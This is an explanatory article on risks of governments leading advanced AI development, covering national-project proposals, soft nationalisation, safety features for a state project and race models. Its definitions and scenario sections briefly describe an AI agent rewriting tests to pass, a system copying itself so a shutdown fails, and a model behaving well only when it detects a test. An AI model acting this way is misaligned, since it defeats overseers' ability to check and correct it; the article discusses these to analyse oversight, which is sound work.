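# Risks from State-Led Development of Advanced AI

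## What state-led development of advanced AI means

State-led development of advanced AI is the development of very capable AI in which a government mainly sets the goals, pace or safeguards. The government may own the project or direct private companies that do the work. So far, private companies, most of them American or Chinese, have built the most capable general-purpose systems, some of which armed forces and intelligence agencies use. Since 2024, several writers and one official US commission have predicted or urged a national project, a single large AI effort that one state runs or directs. They usually model it on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

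People who expect AI to exceed human ability disagree about whether a national project to build it would be desirable. Some think only a government could guard and supervise such a system. Others fear that a government worried about armed rivals would move too fast to deal with the danger of losing control of the system.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. A single AGI system could draft a contract as well as a lawyer and also repair a power station's software. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people in almost every domain. It would greatly outperform the best lawyers and engineers, and probably the best generals.

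*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) explains why the two ideas are closely related. A machine with human-level understanding would keep the speed and memory of a computer, so even one with a high-school pupil's grasp of English could memorise all of Wikipedia. It might also improve itself, then use those improvements to improve itself further, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion.

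Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Failures can be mundane. For example, programmers might ask an AI agent to make a faulty program pass its tests, and the agent might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. The programmers can still notice the change and undo it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. For example, a system defending a military network might copy itself to machines its operators do not know about, so that their order to shut it down no longer works.

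A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the example of stealthy drone swarms that could destroy a country's nuclear deterrent in a first strike. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon". They expect it to behave more like a general-purpose technology, where the advantage goes to the country that applies it best across its economy and defences. If they are right, a lead of a few months in the laboratory matters much less, and one of the main reasons for a crash programme no longer holds.

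A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. For example, a government might move its AI researchers to a guarded site only to keep out spies. A rival government that cannot see inside could reasonably suspect a weapons programme and set up a guarded site of its own.

US government documents now use "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, which is easily confused with "superintelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026), applies the new term to the same systems that US law already calls artificial intelligence. The legal definition includes any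 machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, such as software that suggests films. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that agencies have mostly complied with the rebrand, but unevenly. The State Department's web page on Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, uses the new name at the top and then uses "AI" four times in the text below. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. A federal programme with "Super Intelligence" in its title is therefore not evidence that the government is building superintelligence.

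### Degrees of state lead

Government involvement in AI ranges from military purchasing to outright ownership. A government that is only a military customer buys or licenses a model, and the company decides what to build and on what terms to sell it.

A government that only buys AI services may still want control over how the models are used. Anthropic supplied its Claude models for classified work but refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon pushed back in early 2026. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (Cairo Review, 2026) argues that the dispute was over who defines the limits of safe and lawful use. On that view, the important questions are who has custody of a model, who can authorize its release and who has the final say over its use, and a government can acquire all of these powers without buying shares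 in the developer.

Soft nationalisation is government control of private AI companies through contracts, ownership stakes, vetoes or emergency powers, without taking the companies over. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) lists thirteen sets of levers available to the US government, each ranging from mild to severe. For training new models, the government could require companies to report large training runs, then to get prior approval, then to hold licences, and finally ban runs above a certain size. For management, it could start with advisers and move on to board seats, for which the paper cites the government's treatment of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Cheng and Katzke expect officials to exert more control as their security concerns grow, until the line between regulation and nationalisation becomes unclear.

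Government shareholdings are a poor measure of how far AI development has become state-led. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts them among the signs that nationalisation has already begun, and cites reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. But Kalash also wants any such stake to be passive, with voting rights capped or suspended. Officials would then receive money but have no say over safeguards. A veto over releases would give them a great deal of say, even though it would bring in no money.

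In a state-directed consortium, the government combines the leading companies in one programme while their shareholders keep their shares. Aschenbrenner expects this form and compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with the aircraft makers Boeing and Lockheed Martin. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests the Defense Production Act as a legal route. This 1950 US law lets the executive control the distribution of supplies and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. If officials used it to claim most of the computing power needed for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day), nobody outside the project could train one, even without a ban.

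The most direct form of state-led development is a state-owned project, in which the government owns the computers and the finished models and employs or directly commands the people who build them.

The United States is in the early stages of soft nationalisation. Its leading labs remain private, but by mid-2026 officials were seeking early access to new models and had temporarily restricted access to one of them, Anthropic's Fable 5. China is further along, because the party and the state already steer private labs through model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power.

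No public evidence shows that any government now trains a frontier model itself. The Cairo Review describes the US government as an evaluator, early user and security partner of the labs, not their owner or operator, and China's leading labs as commercial firms under close supervision. The closest US programme is the Genesis Mission, which pools data, supercomputers and expertise from the national laboratories, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*. Its stated purpose is scientific research. India and the Gulf states put public money or computing power into AI companies, which is different from training the models themselves.

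A secret project is harder to rule out. In 2020, Levin and Maas thought that one would at least have produced persistent rumours, because AI researchers then worked so openly. That reasoning is weaker now because, as Aschenbrenner pointed out, the leading labs had stopped publishing their most important methods by 2024.

### The idea of a national project

In 2020, Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell when AGI is one crash programme away. Others had already compared AI to the atomic bomb, but Levin and Maas turned the comparison into a question that might be answerable.

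Levin and Maas's answer depends on whether more money would speed up progress. Some problems have a small "surface area", meaning they do not divide into parts that many teams can work on at once. They argue that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and still had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend it on. By 1942 physicists had a list of separate engineering problems, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosive charges, and money could speed up work on all of them at once. Levin and Maas call the equivalent stage for AI the "runway", when the main theoretical discoveries have been made and a very large effort could complete the remaining work within several years.

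One paper uses the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme to gauge how large a state-led AI effort could be. Each took about 0.4 percent of US national income at its peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year when the paper was written. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build. The paper attributes the difference to strategic urgency.

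They propose six signs that the runway is near:

- researchers can list the sub-problems that together would yield AGI;
- they can estimate how much progress a given amount of data and computing power will bring;
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare individual insight;
- several approaches to each bottleneck can proceed in parallel;
- experiments give quick results;
- companies and governments start behaving as if they know something, for instance by raising far larger sums.

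The political part of the argument has held up best. As long as governments believe that no amount of money would get them to AGI soon, they give up little by cooperating. Once they believe that enough money would, each has reason to start a project, and each can work out that its rivals have the same reason. Levin and Maas compare this to a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Governments can face this dilemma even if none has aggressive aims or is right about the science, because a government that merely suspects that enough money would get it to AGI soon may start early to avoid being second.

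In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year. That is no longer true, as Cheng and Katzke put private funding of the frontier AI industry at more than $1 trillion by 2024. Their figure also weakens the 2020 assumption that private funders could not afford a programme on this scale, so the need for money alone no longer gives a state a reason to step in.

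In a June 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner gave other reasons for state-led development and forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, as AI grows more capable, Washington comes to agree that it will decide wars. The leading labs "voluntarily" merge, Congress provides trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. Aschenbrenner argues that start-ups cannot keep their work from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command something so powerful. He cites as a precedent the spring of 2020, when the US government ignored Covid-19 for weeks and then shut down the country and spent more than a tenth of national income.

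Aschenbrenner presents all this more as a prediction than a recommendation, and admits he has no confidence that a government project would be competent. Cheng and Katzke dispute the prediction. They argue that the companies involved are among the largest in the world, that a takeover would meet enormous legal and political resistance, and that officials could get most of what they want through less drastic measures. Events up to late 2026 fit their account better, since government influence has grown while the labs have stayed separate and private, but the dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not yet arrived.

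The idea reached Congress five months after the essay appeared, in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The report, dated 19 November, made its first recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive domains and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers mean by superintelligence. All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole.

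Despite its name, the proposal describes something closer to a consortium than to the original Manhattan Project. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the US system for allocating industrial goods to defence. The recommendation spells out only these two measures, and neither concerns testing, alignment or control.

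Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, attacked that gap the next day. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he called the plan "a suicide race". He argued that a system better than people at all thinking would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very quickly, and that nobody knows how to control the result. Chessen and Martell accepted a national programme of similar cost but objected to secrecy and military command, which they warned would lose the public's trust and could provoke the race with China that the United States should avoid. They wanted a public, civilian-led programme, like Apollo, with heavy investment in safety research.

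### The questions at issue

These disputes rest on a disagreement about whether a state developer would put near threats and advantage over rivals ahead of the danger of losing control of its own system. Aschenbrenner imagines a case in which the alignment tests on a new system are ambiguous and a three-month delay might clear them up, but intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. A government with a near-term threat focus, one that gives present rivals priority over slower or less certain dangers, would proceed without the delay.

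It is unclear whether the caution of public institutions would offset such pressures. Governments have rules, testing regimes, oversight bodies and long habits of handling dangerous things. These can restrain a project even when its leader is impatient, but they may not do so in time. It is also unclear how the answers would affect a race between national projects, in which each side speeds up because it expects the other to, making development somewhat less safe.

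No state has built superintelligence, so nobody can settle these questions by observation, and all the other evidence has limits. Strategic arguments are only as reliable as their assumptions about governments. Mathematical models make those assumptions exact, but somebody still has to choose them. Past weapons programmes are real cases, but their bombs never resisted the people who made them, as advanced AI might. The safety records of armed forces cover decades of dangerous work, mostly with equipment whose behaviour engineers understood. Current policy shows how governments act while companies still own the models, and governments could act differently once they have models of their own. War games and surveys address advanced AI directly, but the participants are guessing and face no consequences if they are wrong.

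## Why a state developer might be more or less careful than a company

Some people expect a state developer to neglect loss of control, and others expect it to be more careful than a company. Both views compare a state with a company, but it is easy to assess only one of the two. A government that underrates loss of control might still take it more seriously than a start-up that needs to raise money soon.

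### The case that states favour near threats

According to one argument, a project run by security agencies will put too little effort into preventing loss of control, even if everyone who works on it is honest and capable. The argument depends on three premises. First, security agencies exist to watch and defeat particular adversaries. Second, legislators and the press punish officials who let a rival get ahead, but rarely punish those who neglect an unproven danger that everyone shares. Third, secrecy keeps out the critics who might correct this imbalance.

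The premise about adversaries is the easiest to support. Richard Danzig, US Navy secretary under President Clinton, compared bureaucracies to AI models in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025. A model's output depends on its "weights", the numbers set during training, and a bureaucracy's decisions similarly depend on its existing priorities. The US Army prioritizes land warfare and the Navy prioritizes the sea. Cyber warfare has no service of its own, so it loses out in budgets and promotions. Loss of control is at a greater disadvantage because it has neither a service of its own nor an enemy behind it.

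The US armed forces seek technological superiority over every potential adversary, and one strong reason is that superiority deters attack. *Technology Roulette* (2018), Danzig's study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts this reasoning. But it points out that deterrence only works on people who are deciding whether to attack, so it does not prevent accidents. Superiority can even add to the danger, because rivals soon acquire each new technology, often with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets, and more systems can then interact in unexpected ways. Danzig expected the American security establishment to repeatedly lose control of technologies it created. He thought keeping humans in the loop would help little, and less as time went on.

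Danzig used "loss of control" to mean accidents, sabotage and unforeseen effects in several technologies, including synthetic biology, as well as AI systems that resist correction. The study is a good argument that a lead over rivals does not protect a country from its own inventions. It is weaker evidence that officials will ignore the problem, since Danzig was a former insider who urged the security community to plan for accidents and work with opponents on shared controls.

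Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, studied the same failure among great powers. In *Existential Security* (2020), he proposed a security policy that would protect humankind instead of a nation, and warned that thinking in terms of national security could make threats to human survival worse. In his later doctoral dissertation, he asked why states so often fail to act against such threats (abstract in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*).

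Sears's answer builds on securitisation, which happens when leaders persuade an audience that something threatens its survival and so justifies extraordinary measures. Macrosecuritisation is the same process on behalf of a much larger group, here all of humanity. No world authority can speak for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Sears thought three conditions decide whether they do: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups the public listens to on security, and what leaders themselves believe about the threat. When these conditions favour seeing security in national terms, fear of the other side outweighs fear of the common danger. Sears tested the theory on attempts to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, on the Biological Weapons Convention, and on AI since 2014.

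Rivalry does not always prevent a treaty, since states agreed the Biological Weapons Convention in the middle of the Cold War. For AI, the matter was still unsettled when *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analysed 25 texts from government agencies, technical bodies and the media. It found two ways of talking about AI side by side. One names adversaries and justifies emergency measures, and the other treats AI as a risk to manage through ordinary regulation. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) calls earlier explanations of the failures ad hoc. It looks instead at how people think about time, because calling something an existential threat implies that humanity's time may be limited. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) asks whether Sears's proposed remedy would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

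Another limit of Sears's theory here is that it compares states with what humanity needs, not with companies. No company can speak for humanity either, and none has a duty to try.

An episode in 2026 was a small test of the premise about blame. On 21 May President Trump was due to sign an order creating a government review of the most powerful models before release. *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks called him hours before the ceremony to argue that the 90-day review window would slow American labs in their competition with China. Trump cancelled the signing, and on 2 June he approved a version in which review is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days. Fear of falling behind therefore defeated a precaution, as the argument predicts. But two of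 the three callers run companies that build AI, so pressure from industry helped to stop a stricter rule that the government had been about to adopt.

Fear of blame also makes officials more careful. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024), a study of research in national security agencies, points out that when soldiers die in an accident or a test satellite crashes in another country, investigators look for whoever approved the programme. Risky spending that a private firm would encourage can count as waste or abuse when the money is public. Managers in agencies that work openly therefore turn down even pilot studies of risky ideas. This fear is weak only for dangers like loss of control, which has no past disaster to point to and might leave nobody to hold an inquiry.

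Joseph and Poznansky model how secrecy weakens this restraint as a game between a researcher and a manager. Running a controversial experiment harms both of them politically, and so does deploying the result. Whoever makes the decision suffers the full harm, while the other suffers only a fraction of it.

These invented numbers illustrate the mechanism. Suppose the experiment has an even chance of success, and whoever authorises it loses 4 points. Success is worth 10 points each to the manager and the researcher, but whoever approves deployment loses another 4. For each decision, the person who did not make it loses a quarter as much as the person who did. A manager asked to approve the experiment openly would lose 4 points for an expected gain of 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3, and so refuses. A researcher who runs it in secret also loses 4 points, but leaves the manager to approve deployment, and so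 goes ahead for an expected gain of 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5.

Surprisingly, the manager chooses not to ask about the experiment, even if asking is free and would reveal everything. A manager who does not ask bears only 1 point of the loss from the experiment and still expects 3 points of benefit, for a net gain of 2. A manager who asks must either stop the work and gain nothing, or take responsibility for it and lose 1 point. The manager makes the same choice even when the manager and the researcher want exactly the same things.

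In an AI project, the experiment might be a training run that goes further than the leaders would have approved, and they would have a reason not to find out. Joseph and Poznansky also see a benefit in secrecy, because secret teams test more wild ideas and then drop more of them. Their two cases are MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to master mind control, and CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite programme. But dropping bad ideas after a pilot is a safeguard only if the pilot is reasonably safe, and according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a powerful enough model could escape human control before its training is complete.

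The computer-security blog page *When is a "Search" minus the Quantum Theory, for Law Professors* (2018) quotes a passage in which Danzig says the security establishment naturally tends to hide technological risks and avoid outsiders who might cause trouble. Danzig thought this was unwise even from the establishment's point of view, because a programme with few supporters is vulnerable to overreaction when an accident becomes public.

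Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. A government has a selfish reason to worry about loss of control, since it would lose control of the system along with the operators, and its generals want weapons that obey orders. Leaders can more easily neglect the danger when it looks like a speculative threat to humanity than when it looks like a breach in the chain of command, so how careful they are may depend heavily on which way it is described to them.

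A focus on the near term could also make a state slow to build advanced AI. In the ChinaTalk interview, Danzig described armed forces that spend on today's readiness and put off new technology to a distant future when they expect it to do everything. The co-host Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, recalled officials who agreed that AI was a very big deal but gave as their example a process it might speed up by 30 percent. Officials who think this way do not start crash programmes, and if they become dangerous, it will be after something convinces them that AGI is close and that a rival may get it.

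Danzig's own position shows how strong the pull of near-term advantage can be. *Technology Roulette* explained very clearly why superiority is not the same as security, but in 2025 Danzig wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI much faster, because whoever first uses it to repair their own software and break into other people's gains a large but temporary advantage. The reversal is only partial. Danzig doubts that AGI will arrive all at once, and Danzig's first recommendation is more expertise in government, which would also help officials to recognise a dangerous system.

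### The case that states would be more careful

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave some support to state development in 2026, when he said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to the technology news site Futurism. He added that he did not know, and that such a project did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. He made the remark during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when several people in the industry were talking about nationalisation as a threat. The remark is a notable concession because Altman would lose a great deal from such a project, but he gave no argument for it.

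The argument that a state would be more careful than a company has four parts. A government does not need to profit from AI, so it can wait. It is responsible for everyone the technology might harm, not only for shareholders. It can stop other developers in its own country, which no company can do. It also has long experience with technologies that kill people when they go wrong.

Critics on the left object mainly to the companies' profit motive. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Ackerman attacks a bill promoted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing a billion dollars of damage. Ackerman also cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and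 still works there, and calls this "capitalist nihilism". In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman rejects any compensation for the owners, calls the question one of sovereignty, and proposes using the Defense Production Act to nationalize the companies.

Senator Bernie Sanders has a milder plan, a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the shares would come with votes, board seats, and the power to block decisions that the government considers bad for citizens. Unlike the passive stake that Kalash recommends, these powers would give officials a say over safeguards. Reason objects that building AI on human knowledge does not make the public its owner, and that Washington wants the same shares and vetoes whether it cites democracy or national security.

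The libertarian reply to confiscation is mostly about property, but one could also object on safety grounds. A government without a profit motive still has other motives, and it can want a lead over China as badly as any investor wants a return. Ackerman worries that AI companies are embedding themselves in the "Security State", but confiscation would remove only the oligarchs, and that state would have the models.

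Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the law that Ackerman wants to use, but for a very different purpose, in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, according to a Washington Post report cited in The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company*. The Pentagon held that it should be free to use the AI in any lawful way. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, but the company was prepared to lose a $200 million contract instead.

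In that dispute, the company defended the limits and the government tried to remove them, which counts against the expectation that public responsibility produces caution. But the dispute was about how to use a finished model, so it is weak evidence of how either side would treat a warning sign during training. Anthropic's restraint is also conditional. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, its safety policy lets the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer is overtaking it.

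A patient government has an advantage because a public laboratory can spend five years on alignment without selling anything. But patience can also lead officials to delay precautions. In the ChinaTalk interview, Danzig recalls trying in the 1990s to get some American troops vaccinated against anthrax. Some members of the Joint Staff, the officers who support the country's top military commanders, preferred to wait for a vaccine that would work against every biological threat, although no such vaccine was coming.

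The strongest argument for state development is that a government can stop domestic rivals. Companies that would each prefer to slow down may keep going because they cannot trust the others to do the same. A government could set one threshold for pausing and apply it to everyone, so that no American developer gained by having the weakest safeguards. Stopping rivals would also leave fewer projects that could go wrong. But a government has this power only within its own country. If a foreign government runs the competing projects, merging the domestic ones replaces a race between companies with a race between states that have armies and a history of distrust.

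Experience with deadly technology may also make a state developer more careful. The US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines have excellent safety records, as *Machine Failing* (2024) acknowledges, although scholars dispute how far the lessons apply to military software.

How careful a state developer is depends a lot on which officials are in charge. Some American national security officials spent decades managing nuclear deterrence with great care. Others ran the Iran-Contra affair in the 1980s, when members of the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to fund rebels in Nicaragua. An urgent, secret project might well attract people like the second group, and Joseph and Poznansky describe the person it would need as an "unscrupulous patriot". Such a researcher is indifferent to the moral and political drawbacks of an experiment but cares a great deal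 about the harm to the country if a bad project goes ahead. In their model, this concern for the country makes the researcher report failures honestly. So researchers on a secret project could be reckless about what they try and still fairly truthful about the results, at least to their own managers.

### Building caution into a state project

If a state's caution depends on who is in charge and who can see the work, rules might add some of the caution that leaders' character and public scrutiny don't provide. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven "safety features" in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the US government has already brought AGI development under its direct control.

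Bad news may never reach the people in charge, so one feature is a system for passing information upwards. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scale up a model by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. Urgent warnings would travel through something like CRITIC, a government system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Employees who disagree with their superiors could remain anonymous by having someone else take the matter to a panel for them.

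Hastings-Woodhouse also wants to change whistleblower law. The law now protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to demonstrate when experts disagree about whether the danger exists. The proposed wording would protect contractors who reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would address the tendency to ignore unproven harms.

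The pause rules are meant to counter momentum. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by going to one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. The president could also order a halt.

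Restarting would be harder than stopping. At set points, such as before training begins or before the project uses a new model in its own research, the team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas a project under pressure tends to put it on the doubters.

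Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a civilian board of technical experts, with binding powers from Congress, oversee the technical safety of a state AI project. The board would leave strategy to others, so that fear of China has less influence on its judgement. The Manhattan Project had a civilian committee in 1945, but its four scientific advisers were not full members and could only make recommendations. An internal audit team would examine the project's safety methods, and a separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Keeping the risk team apart from the project's managers should make it harder for the managers to adjust the estimate to suit a decision they have already made.

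Two more features address the foreign rival. An intelligence division would track other countries' progress and plan for crises. It would be separate from the developers, who have an incentive to exaggerate how close the competition is. A verification project, probably at a national laboratory, would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, for example through controls inside the chips. Without such checks, a government that wanted to stop could not be sure that anyone else had. The last feature is a plan for using AI to do AI research, with a hard limit on how much this speeds up the work. If the work went 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

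These proposals address the pressures well, but the people who would have to adopt them are under the same pressures. A president who dropped a 90-day review because it might help China seems unlikely to sign a law that lets a junior engineer stop the national project. The rules would also be hard to meet, because nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, as Hastings-Woodhouse admits. A project that followed them would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it should accept that delay.

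### A warning sign with a rival three months behind

Suppose the director of an American national project learns that the project's newest model seems to behave well only when it detects a test. Researchers want two months to find out whether the result is real. Intelligence analysts report that the rival project is three months behind.

The director thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is misaligned, and going ahead would then do 100 units of harm. The analysts might be wrong about the rival, so there is also a 20 percent chance that it would take the lead during a pause, which would do 30 units of harm. The expected harm is therefore 10 units from going ahead and 6 from pausing, if two months are enough to find and fix the problem. On these numbers, the director should pause.

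If states favour near threats, the director will give less weight to a catastrophe than to being overtaken by the rival. Congress will ask who ordered the delay if the rival gets ahead, but blame for a catastrophe will be shared, and Congress may not survive to assign it. A director who counts the harm from a catastrophe at half its value puts the expected harm of going ahead at 5, below the 6 for pausing, and continues. Any weight below 60 percent has the same effect, so the bias does not have to be extreme. Bad intelligence could lead even an unbiased director to continue. If the director believes the chance of being overtaken is 35 percent, the expected harm of pausing is 10.5, above the 10 for going ahead.

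According to the argument that states are more careful, the director of a state project with a three-month lead would pause for two months. The lead is long enough to cover the delay, and the project has no investors to satisfy, no customers to lose, and no domestic competitor that could release a model in the meantime. The head of a private company with another American company three months behind would have more reason to continue, because the competitor could take its customers during the delay.

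The proposed safety features would make the director's attitude matter less. An engineer could have stopped the run before the director heard about it, and the board would decide whether to restart. If the board had five members and needed four votes to restart, two unconvinced members could keep the model off. The separate intelligence division would check the claim about the rival, and the board would consider only whether the model was safe.

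All of this assumes a comfortable lead. If the rival were three weeks behind, the chance of being overtaken during a two-month pause might be 80 percent. The expected harm would then be 24 from pausing and 10 from continuing, so even an unbiased director would continue unless a rule forbade it or the rival agreed to stop too.

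## Mathematical models of races between national projects

The director who had to decide on a two-month pause assumed that the rival project was a fixed number of months behind. In a real race, the rival's government makes a similar calculation, and each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. A modeller lists the players and their options, gives each player a number for how much it values every outcome (its payoff), and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can still leave every player worse off than another set of choices would, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

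These models are useful for finding out which quantities matter and whether each one makes a race safer or more dangerous. Their numbers do not measure any real country.

### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

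A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. The US government would presumably have a low e towards a British project and a much higher one towards a Chinese project.

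Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ (delta) be the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. It therefore has two options:

- It can cut its safety to just under s − Δ and win. This is worth almost s − Δ, because that is the chance that its AI works.
- It can let the leader win. This is worth (1 − e) × s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the laggard values that outcome at 1 − e.

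The laggard will overtake if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ/e. If its lead, Δ, is at least e, it can choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for the top team.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With the same technology and lead but enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The leader can be more careful when enmity is lower because losing is less bad for the laggard. The laggard could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.3, for an expected payoff just under 0.3, but letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

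### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over many possible races by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Races are safer when μ is large, because capability then matters much more than anything a team could gain by skipping precautions.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. With μ = 1, e = 1 and public capabilities, the formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 83 percent for five.

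Extra information can also raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. It is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. A team that knows no team's capability cannot tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When capabilities are public, a strong team also takes risks if it sees another close behind.

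However, the ranking can change with the parameter values. When μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42 percent with public knowledge and 56 percent with private knowledge.

The results so far assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing for a new military technology and allows for luck. Its decisiveness parameter, m, measures how reliably better performance wins. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores (capability minus safety) and exp is the exponential function, state 1 wins with probability exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52 percent of the time if m = 1, 73 percent if m = 10, and 99 percent if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e, which confirms the earlier result.

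Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In one set of simulations, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information made the race safer when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. A state gains little by cutting corners when luck plays a large part, even if it can see that the race is close, but when performance decides the race, two states that can see they are nearly level will both abandon their precautions. Openness is therefore safest early on, while nobody is sure how to build the technology.

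Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the dangers of guessing a rival's strength. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when the United States learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example fits the model but does not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose it as an illustration.

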